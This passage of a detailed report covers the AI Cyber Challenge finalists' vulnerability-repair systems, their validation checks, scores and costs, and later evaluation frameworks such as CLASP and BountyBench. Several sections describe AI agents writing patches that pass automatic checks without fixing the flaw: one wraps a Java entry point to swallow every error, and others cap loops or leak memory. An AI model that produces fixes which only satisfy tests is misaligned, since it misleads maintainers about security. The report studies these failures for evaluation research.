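Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system had a separate diagnosis stage before they generated a patch. In all but Atlantis, this stage could compare several proofs of the same flaw. If two inputs cause failures in different places, such as the picture reader's copying and thumbnail routines, the code that both depend on is more likely to be the cause. Shellphish's system also ranked possible causes without a language model, by combining evidence from crash records, static analysers and other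 sources.

The remaining three systems went directly from the crash report to a patch, so the model had to work out the cause while writing the fix. In every system, the model could search the project's code and received details of earlier failed patches. Several also gave it an index of the code or let it examine the program as it ran. Five had a model review failures before the next attempt.

### Five checks on a patch

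The five checks were building the program, rerunning proofs, running the project's tests, asking a model to judge the patch and fuzzing the patched program. Every system checked that its patches built. The table shows how the systems used the other four checks, based on Zhang and colleagues' description of the submitted code.

| Team | Proofs rerun during drafting | Proofs rerun before submission | Project tests | Model as judge | Fuzzing after the patch |
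| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 1 | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Yes | No | No |
| Theori | All | All | Yes | No | No |
| Fuzzing Brain | 1 | Up to 5 | Yes | Only for patches without a proof | 25 seconds, only for patches without a proof |
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per flaw | Up to 20 per flaw | Yes | Yes | 5 minutes |
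| 42-b3yond-6ug | All | All | No | No | No |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Building the patched program catches broken code but is almost no test of its security. Rerunning the proof is a much better check, but Team Atlanta calls patches that pass it only "likely correct". It gives the example of a bad Java patch that wraps the program's entry point in code that catches every error, so the proof no longer produces a visible failure.

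Testing a patch against more proofs helps if they reach the fault by different routes, but it takes longer. Atlantis and the system from Fuzzing Brain therefore used one proof while drafting a patch and added more before submission. The project's own tests had the same gaps in coverage that had allowed GenProg's patches to pass.

A model acting as a judge can assess aspects of a patch that have no ready-made test. In Atlantis, the judge checked whether the patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. In Shellphish's system, it looked for side effects and for superficial fixes that an attacker could easily bypass. But a judge may repeat the error that led to a faulty patch, and so approve it.

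A new crash when fuzzing the patched program shows that something is still wrong, without relying on a model's assessment. But fuzzing can only find failures that the fuzzer and sanitizer detect. A patch that made every picture slightly the wrong colour would pass five minutes of fuzzing, and five days of fuzzing would probably miss the error too.

In a DEF CON talk published by o2lab, Fuzzing Brain's developers listed patch validation among the problems the field should tackle next, because it consisted only of the usual proof reruns and functionality tests.

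Time limited how much checking a system could do. Building and testing a large program takes minutes or longer. Team Atlanta reports more than ten minutes for nginx, a web server. Atlantis and Shellphish's system both saved parts of earlier builds to speed this up. Atlantis also had a 30-minute limit for each flaw so it could handle dozens of tasks at once. For Wireshark, the build alone used most of that time, leaving little for repair.

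### Duplicates, alerts and bundles

Ten proofs may expose the same flaw, and a system that submitted a patch for each would have nine surplus patches lowering its accuracy. Four systems therefore looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every proof they had. Atlantis and Buttercup recalculated the set whenever a new proof arrived and submitted any new patch immediately. 42-b3yond-6ug did this once an hour. It also produced "super patches", each of which fixed two or more flaws that might look unrelated.

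Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting a patch, in case a better one appeared. In the 12-hour example, an hour's delay lowers a patch's score by a quarter of a point. Submitting one surplus patch lowers the score by less than that if everything else submitted is accurate, but submitting several could lower it by more.

Teams handled alerts according to how much they trusted a model's judgement. Atlantis and Buttercup confirmed an alert only when it matched a proof. They never rejected one, because a missing proof might mean only that the system had failed to find it. Fuzzing Brain's system also confirmed some alerts on a model's judgement. Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug let a model confirm or reject alerts. RoboDuck compared each alert with its list of suspected flaws and rejected it if nothing matched. It could change the verdict later, but lost some time and accuracy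 by doing so.

Bundling proofs with patches took little extra work, because most patches began with a proof and the system already knew which one. The teams generally avoided guessing at other links, since one wrong link made the whole bundle wrong.

### Many patchers, a fixed workflow or an agent in charge

The top three teams organised this work very differently.

Team Atlanta assumed that any part of its system, Atlantis, might fail. Atlantis had three separate bug-finding systems: one for C, one for Java and one for both languages. The C system made extensive changes to how a program was built so that its fuzzers could collect more information. The system for both languages did not change the build, so it could keep running if the C system's changes broke something.

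Atlantis applied the same idea to repair. Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents, six built by the team and two adapted from general coding tools. The agents searched the code and divided up the work in different ways, and Atlantis stopped when one of them produced a patch that passed its checks. This approach depends on good checks, because if they accept a wrong patch even occasionally, running more agents gives more chances for one to get through.

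To leave less to language models, Trail of Bits divided the work of its system, Buttercup, into a fixed sequence and used the models only where conventional tools fell short. In repair, one agent diagnosed the flaw, a second chose a strategy and a third wrote the patch. When a step failed, a fourth examined the failure and guided the next attempt. Trail of Bits thought mid-priced models would be good enough because each agent had a narrow job, and its *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge* notes that Buttercup used no reasoning models.

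Buttercup used models for narrow jobs but still made more than 100,000 requests to them in the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025). Its patches included a one-line change that scored and the longest patch in the contest, at over 300 lines. The company takes the long patch as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code, but length is weak evidence of that, since many flaws need only a small correction in the right place.

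Theori gave its agents the most control. In its system, RoboDuck, the repair agent decided what to examine, wrote a patch, read the results and chose its next step. It could send questions about the program to a second agent, which searched the code and returned an answer, keeping the details of the search out of the repair agent's working context. RoboDuck organised its work around suspected flaws, so a suspicion could lead to a proof, a patch or a verdict on an alert without going through a fixed sequence of steps.

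Even so, Theori restricted its agents considerably. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) has sections on decomposing the task, curating the tools and structuring complex outputs. RoboDuck differed from Buttercup mainly in that its model usually chose the next step within a task, whereas Buttercup's engineers had mostly chosen it in advance.

The final ranking does not show which design repairs code best, because some systems failed partway through the contest for reasons unrelated to their patching methods. No one has tested the three designs on the same platform with equal resources.

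### Patching without a proof

In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for patching it. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, so DARPA dropped the requirement for the final. RoboDuck, Fuzzing Brain's system and Lacrosse then submitted patches for flaws they suspected but had not proved.

This is sensible because some flaws are obvious in the code but difficult to trigger. A missing length check may be easy to see, but reaching that code may require an input that the program will decompress, decrypt and accept as valid. A developer who noticed the missing check would probably add it without first building such an input.

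Without a proof to rerun, the system loses its best check on whether the flaw exists and whether the patch fixes it. The three teams limited the damage from wrong patches mainly by delaying patches that had no proof and restricting their number.

- RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its patches with proofs had done. According to Trail of Bits, Theori allowed at most two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof, a ratio that came from a mathematical model of the scoring.
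- Fuzzing Brain's system waited until half the time had gone. It had a model rank the suspected flaws, then put the patches through a model judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing.
- Lacrosse held its patches until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Waiting gave the system time to find a proof, which would allow a proper check and might show that a planned patch was unnecessary. But waiting also lowered the score. A patch submitted halfway through earned at most 4.5 points, and one submitted near the deadline earned little more than 3.

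The scoring formula penalized a few wrong guesses only lightly. In the 12-hour example, adding one useless patch to three accurate submissions lowers the score by about 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw at the halfway mark would add 4.5. On those figures, a guess is worth making even if it has only about a 1% chance of being right. Two useless patches lower the score by 0.24 points in total, so Theori's limit looks cautious for a system that had other successes in the same task. Large numbers of bad guesses were riskier, because 12 would have lowered the score by 3.84 points.

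Team Atlanta made the opposite choice. Atlantis could generate patches without proofs, but the team disabled this after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. It credits Theori with three correct patches produced this way and wants to explore the method. These patches show that the method can work on real code, but Team Atlanta does not give the number of attempts, so they don't show how often it works.

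Some systems also fixed flaws they had neither proved nor set out to fix. The organisers had put the same memory error in five places within one large function of shadowsocks-libev, a program for routing internet traffic. Three systems fixed instances they had not proved, although two of the three started a patch only when they had proof of a flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that some systems recognised the repeated pattern and wrote patches that corrected every instance at once.

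## August 2025: the results of the AI Cyber Challenge

Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had inserted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11, all in Java programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average time to a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per "competition task".

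A flaw counts towards these totals if any of the seven systems found it. The best single system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, proved 43 flaws and patched 31, including any real ones it scored for, so anyone using only Atlantis can expect noticeably lower numbers than these totals. The 45-minute average covers only patches that the systems submitted, so it excludes flaws that nobody patched.

### Why the percentages differ

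The programme's manager, Andrew Carney, presented the results at DEF CON. The slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, report that the systems found 77% of the inserted flaws and patched 61%, and CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the same figures. Those percentages were based on 70 inserted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the percentages to 86% and 68%, though the numbers of flaws found and patched did not change. DARPA does not account for the other seven. The organisers had prepared 53 tasks but left five out of the scoring because they lacked harnesses, so the seven flaws may have been in those five tasks.

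In one sentence, the corrected article also wrongly describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 43 of the 54 vulnerabilities they identified, which is 80%. The 68% is the share of all 63 inserted flaws, as the editor's note at the end of the article correctly states. The wording affects the comparison with the semifinal, for which DARPA (2024) and Carney give the figures.

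| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Inserted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

By coincidence, the systems had also patched 68% of the flaws they found in the semifinal. The share of flaws found more than doubled in a year, while the share of found flaws that the systems patched rose much less, so most of the improvement was in discovery. The rules may explain part of the rise in patching, because in the semifinal a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could score.

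The finalists did far better in 2025, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better system design, because the two rounds were quite different tests. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, which did not appear in the final. Language models had improved by the final, and Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* lists "massive" increases in time, computing and AI budgets among the rule changes.

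### What the $152 paid for

On Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost of any success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle. Correctly identifying a static analyser's alert as a false alarm counts as much as writing a 300-line patch. DARPA's comparison with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, therefore favours the AI systems, since companies pay bounties for real flaws.

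The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. Carney gives total spending of $359,000, which at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes. But the counts published by Zhang and colleagues add up to only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, excluding duplicates. The number of successes used to calculate the $152 probably includes repeats, such as the more than 1,200 proofs that Lacrosse produced for a single flaw.

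A more useful figure is a team's total cost per accurate patch, which was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. This covers both repairs and searches for flaws, including searches that found nothing. As a rough guide to later costs, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) reports validating and generating patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws for $1.2 million in model costs, or nearly $1,300 each.

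Cloud computing accounted for more than three-quarters of the contest spending, and no team used up either of its budgets. Team Atlanta spent the most, $103,300 of a possible $135,000.

### What decided the ranking

The next table gives each team's final score, spending and accuracy, from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the contest database. The number of accurate submissions is calculated from their published rates.

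| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
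| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored in all of them, but Trail of Bits' Buttercup gained little after the third phase and Theori's RoboDuck gained little after the fourth. Lacrosse's system was largely inactive after the early phases.

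Wireshark, which arrived in the third phase, probably triggered the two stalls in the middle. Its build produced 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in all, and could crash a system that managed its disks badly. RoboDuck's logs also show it still using language models on first-phase tasks during the third phase, so it may not have been clearing finished work. Lacrosse's developers traced their failure to a central scheduler that ran out of memory. The teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, so nobody can fully reconstruct what went wrong, and the first two explanations are hypotheses.

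Systems that stalled missed some of the easier flaws. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, all came in the third phase or later. Ordinary fuzzing could find most of the flaws inserted in these projects, because the organisers meant the flaws to test patching and how systems handled duplicates. Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability".

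Bugs also hurt systems that kept running. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission code. Shellphish misconfigured its model budget and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available. Atlantis failed without reporting an error on every task based on POI, a Java library for office documents.

Theori lost second place because of the accuracy penalty for wrong submissions. Before the penalty, its system RoboDuck had about 227 points and Buttercup had about 220. The penalty left RoboDuck 8.7 points behind Buttercup, so Theori won the third prize of $1.5 million instead of the second prize of $3 million.

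The scoring formula applied to each task separately, and a dozen useless patches in one task lowered the score far more than one in each of a dozen tasks. Theori's limit on speculative patches had looked cautious, and a few wrong guesses did lower the score very little, but Theori's errors were concentrated in one or two tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck and Fuzzing Brain's system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, which would be a fault in managing submissions more than in writing code.

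### How far ordinary fuzzing would have got

A low score could come from either a weak method or a crashed server, so Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same flaws. The first was parallel fuzzing without a language model. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness, and combined the results of three runs.

It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs more often require highly structured input, and several of the Java flaws made the program hang or exhaust its memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

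The fuzzing baseline ran in easier conditions than the contest systems did. The researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach an inserted flaw, while a contest system might face 47 harnesses without knowing which ones could reach a flaw. The baseline also didn't have to share its machines with dozens of other tasks. A team that entered only fuzzing in the contest would probably have found fewer flaws than the baseline did.

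The finalists together found 22 flaws that the baseline missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that supplied a proposed change to the code, so a model could read the change and work out what input would reach it. Others were in code that could be reached only through regular expressions or compressed data. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this gain. The evidence for that is fairly good, because Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain each found several of these flaws after adding little besides models to basic fuzzing.

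The finalists missed some flaws for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input, so systems that ran each proof once discarded valid proofs. Another, in the video decoder dav1d, needed a sanitizer other than the usual one. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the case correctly. Some systems merged the five flaws in shadowsocks-libev as duplicates because the flaws differed only by line number.

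A harness for pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer hit an easy one, it kept hitting it and could not get any deeper. A system could have patched the easy flaw in its own copy and carried on searching, which could have led to more discoveries. None of the seven systems tried this, and all of them treated repair as a step that comes after discovery.

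### Patches that passed every check and failed review

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents on repair. One was MultiRetrieval, a small part of Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, in a version from August 2025. Both received a working proof of each flaw and the crash report, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent had three runs per flaw and up to three patches per run.

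Two security experts then read every patch that built, stopped the proof and passed the functional tests.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Rejected by the experts | Correctly patched | Model cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 26 | 31 | $222 |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 20 | 33 | $120 |

MultiRetrieval's patches passed the automatic checks for 90% of the flaws, but human reviewers found that only 49% were fixed. The review took a person-week for each agent and cost far more than the model calls.

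When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the rejected patches often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead of crashing. Another, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour, because the conversion at each point also depends on the neighbouring pixels. A patch for a Java library for compressed archives was supposed to stop links inside an archive from pointing outside it, but it rewrote every relative link as an absolute one. The functional tests did not detect this change.

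These errors are subtler than GenProg's deletions. The newer agents wrote plausible code that changed the program's behavior in untested cases.

The careful contest systems did better than the simple agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate, and Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the 38% and 46% of the simple agents' patches that the experts rejected. The comparison is loose because the first two rates come from the contest's scoring and the other two from the experts' close reading. Experts might have found more errors if they had read every contest patch as closely. Shellphish had no inaccurate patches, but it submitted only 11, after strict filtering.

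The finalists correctly patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent fixed, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents did fix. Zhang and colleagues attribute those nine failures mostly to missing proofs, overloaded schedules and crashes. They conclude that a system using only the simple methods, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. That is plausible because two of the top three stalled early, but the system is hypothetical, and making it reliable would be the hard part.

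Bad patches affected more than the patch score in the contest. The teams submitted 99 bundles, and eight were wrong, seven of them because a patch did not work. Later research has worked on getting agents to catch their own wrong patches.

### How hard the inserted flaws were

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, looked up the flaws the organisers had added to it. *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes three invented protocols, each containing much the same crude error, and new code that copied a header of any length into a 64-byte space. Stenberg called the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many tools could now find them.

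Stenberg was also puzzled by a fifth curl task that listed no vulnerabilities. It was presumably one of the eight tasks in which the organisers had inserted none and left the systems to look for real flaws.

Curl may have been one of the easier targets, and Stenberg had not looked closely at the others. Every contest system and both simple repair agents failed to fix the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, where the proof shows that the program never finishes but gives little indication of which line is responsible. Neither the finalists nor the fuzzing baseline found two curl flaws that required an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. The models made too many small mistakes in those steps.

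Anyone can check such judgements, because the tasks, the contest infrastructure and the finalists' systems are publicly available in the AIxCC archive. But a newer model's training data may include the published flaws, so a good score on a rerun would be hard to interpret.

### The real flaws

Flaws that nobody planted are better evidence than planted ones because no organiser chose them to suit the contest. DARPA initially counted 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java. The systemd maintainers found and fixed one of the C flaws at the same time as the contest systems found it. The systems patched none of the six C flaws. They produced 11 patches for the Java flaws, and Carney says three of those came without a proof.

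Later counts were higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct real flaws, 12 of them patched. After the contest, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises security work for open-source projects, had the security firm Ada Logics reproduce each finding before any maintainer heard of it. In *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of that work, Woeste reports that Ada Logics confirmed 27 findings.

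Not all the confirmed flaws were useful to report. Some had disappeared because the project's code had since changed. Google's free fuzzing service had already reported another, which its project had not yet fixed. Others did not count as security problems under the project's own rules. According to POI's documentation, for example, users should expect any kind of exception when POI processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception reveals nothing new. Such a finding could score in the contest, but the maintainer would close the report. Woeste suggests that the systems read a project's documentation before they report anything, which seems easy to try.

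### What the contest could not test

A flaw scored only if a supplied harness could reach it, so the contest did not measure how well the systems would search other code. Projects in the contest had anywhere from one harness to dozens, but many programs have none. Writing harnesses was not part of the contest, although DARPA released a separate tool for generating them when it announced the results.

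Maintainers had no part in the scoring either. Patches earned points by passing tests, but a maintainer might still reject one that slowed the program, duplicated existing code or fixed the problem in the wrong place. Woeste says the organisers sent patches with their reports of the real flaws in "several cases", but doesn't say how many the projects accepted. In October 2025 Stenberg was still waiting for details of some of the scans of curl.

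The teams' later work comes closer to testing whether maintainers accept the systems' output. FuzzingBrain, which grew out of the fourth-placed system, lists 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them, and the projects have patched 36. The maintainers may have written those fixes themselves, so the numbers are better evidence of the system's ability to find flaws than of its ability to patch them.

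The competition did not include deployment. The 45 minutes ended when a system submitted its patch, before anyone had reviewed, released or installed it.

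## 2025: defining and scoring a complete loop

The AI Cyber Challenge gave each system a single total score, and a low score could mean weak patching or a crashed scheduler. Researchers also had tests for individual stages by 2025, but an agent can do well on all of them and still run the whole loop poorly.

Suppose that discovery, proof, diagnosis, patching and verification each succeed 90% of the time, and that their failures are independent. The share of cases that passes through all five is:

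0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

To get 90% of cases through every stage, each stage would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The weakest stage also limits the overall success rate, so a system that finds 10% of the flaws can fix at most 10% of them, however good its patches are.

Real failures are not independent. The total could be as high as 90% if every stage fails on the same difficult flaws, or as low as 50% if each stage fails on different ones. Single-stage tests also tend to supply perfect inputs. A patching test usually provides a working proof and a crash report, while a loop has to use whatever its earlier stages produced.

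Sending failures back can help a lot. If every stage gets a second try with the same odds, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and about 95% of cases complete the loop. But this only works if the loop detects the failure and does something different on the second try. If verification accepts a bad patch, the loop records a success and never tries again.

### The CLASP framework

*SoK: Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents* (Khurana and Jain, 2025) proposed CLASP (Closed-Loop Autonomous Security Performance), a framework for showing where these agents are strong or weak. It rates five security functions and six agent abilities from 1 to 5. CLASP describes how the agent does its share of the work, unlike the autonomy levels A0 to A5, which measure how much work is left to a person.

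| What CLASP rates | Level 1 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function: reconnaissance | Lists the target's basic assets | Ranks the likeliest and most damaging lines of attack |
| Function: exploitation | Notes a plausible vulnerability | Gains control beyond the application itself |
| Function: root cause analysis | Describes the symptoms | Identifies the broader pattern of error |
| Function: patching | Writes a patch that does not compile or apply | Writes a small, maintainable patch that breaks nothing |
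| Function: fix verification | Confirms that the program runs | Checks the whole class of flaw |
| Ability: planning | Follows a fixed prompt | Improves its planning from one task to the next |
| Ability: tool use | Runs one fixed command | Chooses or builds tools according to their value and cost |
| Ability: memory | Keeps nothing beyond the immediate context | Consolidates evidence across tasks |
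| Ability: reasoning | Answers in one pass | Reasons about causes or an opponent's moves |
| Ability: perception | Reads one stream of text | Keeps a model of the target up to date and predicts changes |
| Ability: reflection | Never checks its own work | Improves its strategy from long-term patterns |

A higher level is not always more useful for defence, because a repair often needs only Level 2 exploitation, a harmless proof that the flaw exists. Taking over the whole system may add nothing. CLASP also has no function for deployment, so a system could reach the top level in all five functions without anyone installing its patches.

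Khurana and Jain used the scales to review 21 works from January 2022 to August 2025. The five best-performing agents all scored above 3 for planning and reasoning. Agents with many tools but little planning tended to get stuck. In reconnaissance, a wide choice of tools and a record of what the agent had already seen seemed to help more than deep reasoning. Error handling mattered in longer tasks. PentestGPT, an early attack agent, stopped when a command returned an error, while the later PentestAgent examined the error and changed its approach.

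These findings are fairly weak evidence about what makes an agent succeed. The 21 works used different tests, and the top group for reconnaissance had only six systems. Khurana and Jain mostly report the abilities of the best agents, without showing how many poor agents had them too. Pairs of researchers agreed well when they scored the same papers, but Khurana and Jain call the agreement figures provisional, and the online repository meant to hold the evidence was empty in October 2025.

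One result in the review is easier to trust because it comes from an experiment. An agent exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it was given a description of each flaw, and 7% when it wasn't. A vague report from the discovery stage may therefore cause the loop to fail later, even if the next agent is very capable.

### Five levels of fix verification

CLASP's scale for verification is useful by itself, because "verified" can mean anything from checking that the program starts to searching thoroughly for related flaws. The examples below use the hypothetical picture reader that copied overlong captions.

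1. **The program still runs.** Nobody retries the exploit. The picture reader opens, which says nothing about the flaw.
2. **The original exploit fails.** The test picture with the overlong caption no longer triggers the memory checker.
3. **The software's functions still work.** A comprehensive set of tests confirms, for example, that ordinary captioned pictures still display properly.
4. **A wider search finds no security problems.** This might involve fuzzing or scanning the patched program.
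5. **The whole class of flaw is gone.** The check covers the root cause and its variants, including the thumbnail routine that used the same unchecked length.

Most of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists worked at levels 2 and 3, and a few fuzzed some of their patches.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of check changes the results. It tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++. The three best agents stopped the original proof in more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried several proofs of each flaw, their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. The rates fell again, to roughly half, when the patched program also had to behave like a correctly repaired one on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests.

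Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose correct fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report, so half is probably too pessimistic an estimate for ordinary flaws. But only the checks changed between steps, not the agents or their patches. A loop that stops at level 2 would have counted nearly all of those patches as successes.

### What a test of the whole loop needs

Khurana and Jain found three faults in existing tests: they score the final result without recording how the agent got there, they reset the agent's memory after each task, and they test stages separately although companies run them as a chain. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, raised the first problem again. A final success rate doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence properly or stayed within its permissions.

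Khurana and Jain therefore set five requirements for a test of complete loops:

- **Graded abilities.** Evaluators rate the agent's planning, memory and other abilities alongside the outcome.
- **Linked stages.** Each stage works from what the previous one produced, and evaluators measure the quality of the handoff.
- **Lasting records.** Findings, logs, code changes and decisions carry over between stages and between tasks, so the agent can learn and a person can audit it.
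- **A check for each stage.** A proof has to trigger the flaw, a diagnosis needs evidence, and a patch needs tests before and after it, followed by fuzzing.
- **Limits on budget and risk.** The test caps time, model use and tool calls, and blocks unsafe actions.

The AI Cyber Challenge met some of these requirements, because its systems had to pass work between their stages under fixed budgets. It didn't score diagnosis, and a team could not tell from its points which handoff had failed. Diagnosis may be the hardest stage to check automatically, since two engineers can reasonably describe the same root cause in different words.

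### The Closed-Loop Capability score

For comparisons that need one number, Khurana and Jain define a Closed-Loop Capability (CLC) score:

CLC = efficacy × agent efficiency

efficacy = (w₁ × completion) + (w₂ × fix effectiveness) + (w₃ × cycle efficiency)

Completion is the share of targets that get a plausible patch. Fix effectiveness is the share of those patches that are correct. Cycle efficiency is 1 minus the average fraction of the time budget used, with a minimum of 0. Whoever runs the test chooses the three weights, which add up to 1.

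Imagine a loop that receives 100 flaws. It produces plausible patches for 80, of which 60 are correct, and uses half its time. Completion is 0.8, fix effectiveness is 0.75 and cycle efficiency is 0.5. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

efficacy = 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.72

If agent efficiency is 0.75, the CLC score is 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54.

Khurana and Jain multiply the two parts so that a system gets no credit for failing efficiently. The sum inside the efficacy score partly defeats that purpose, as three more invented loops show.

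| Loop, given 100 flaws | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Time used | Efficacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 80 | 60 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Attempts little but gets it right | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.62 |
| Gets every patch wrong | 80 | 0 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Gives up immediately | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |

(In the last row, fix effectiveness is 0 ÷ 0, which the table treats as 0.) The second loop fixes a sixth as many flaws as the first but scores only 0.10 less, and the fourth scores 0.20 for doing nothing. Multiplying completion by fix effectiveness would avoid this, because it gives the share of all flaws correctly fixed, which is 0.60 for the first loop, 0.10 for the second and zero for the others.

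### Penalising excess ability

Agent efficiency compares the level of each ability that the agent used with the level that the task needed:

- If the agent used at least the level needed, its rating is e^(−β × extra levels).
- If it used less, its rating is the level used ÷ the level needed.

The score is a weighted average of these ratings. The constant β sets the penalty for each level above what the task needs. Khurana and Jain suggest a β of about 0.69 for planning, which halves the rating for each extra level. If the same β applied to the other abilities, an agent could score the 0.75 in the example by matching the task on abilities that carry half the total weight and being one level too high on the rest.

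Some penalty seems reasonable, because an agent that searches hundreds of possible plans to add a length check wastes money. Khurana and Jain propose setting β from the extra cost of each level, but an evaluator could measure that cost directly, in dollars or model calls, without first estimating two levels of ability. The evaluator also judges which level a task needed afterwards, while an agent facing an unfamiliar flaw doesn't know whether a simple plan will be enough.

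The constants can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a task needs level 3 planning. With β at 0.69, an agent at level 2 gets 0.67 and an agent at level 4 gets 0.50, so the agent that plans too little scores higher. With β at 0.3, the agent at level 4 gets 0.74 and the order reverses. Khurana and Jain recommend trying several values to see whether the rankings change.

The penalty also applies to verification, with β between 0.3 and 0.6, and is hardest to defend there. If evaluators decide that rerunning the exploit was enough, a loop that checked the whole class of flaw is counted as three levels too high and gets at most 0.41 for verification. Many of PatchBench's patches passed the simplest check and failed the others, so a score should not discourage extra checking.

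CLASP is currently more useful as a checklist than as a source of scores. Nobody appears to have used the CLC score to evaluate a system, and Khurana and Jain did not calculate it for any of the 21 works they reviewed. Khurana presented the framework to security practitioners in March 2026, in *Rethinking how we evaluate security agents for real-world use*. In the description of a September 2026 talk, Khurana argues that agents with good results on single tasks often fail in multi-stage settings because they lose context between steps, but gives no figures.

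### BountyBench: attack and repair on the same systems

Before CLASP, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and UC Berkeley built *BountyBench*, which tests attack and defence on the same software. It includes 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. The researchers installed the servers and databases by hand and wrote an exploit, a patch and a set of health checks for each flaw. A single task could take tens of hours to prepare.

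One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for developing AI applications. It let a user delete someone else's project because it never checked whether the user had permission. The deletion doesn't cause a crash, so the sanitizers used in the AI Cyber Challenge would miss the flaw. BountyBench handles such flaws by running an exploit against both the vulnerable software and a repaired copy.

- **Detect:** the agent receives the system without being told about a flaw, and has to produce a working exploit. It passes if the exploit works on the original but fails on at least one repaired copy. It can also pass by breaking a health check, for example by making the server unavailable.
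- **Exploit:** the agent receives details of one flaw and has to produce a specified effect, such as deleting a particular test project. The effect must occur on the original and not on the repaired copy.
- **Patch:** the agent receives details of one flaw and changes the code. The supplied exploit must then fail while the health checks still pass.

In May 2025, Zhang, Ji and colleagues reported results for eight agents, each with up to three attempts per task. Three were commercial coding agents, and the other five used a simpler framework the researchers had built.

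| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
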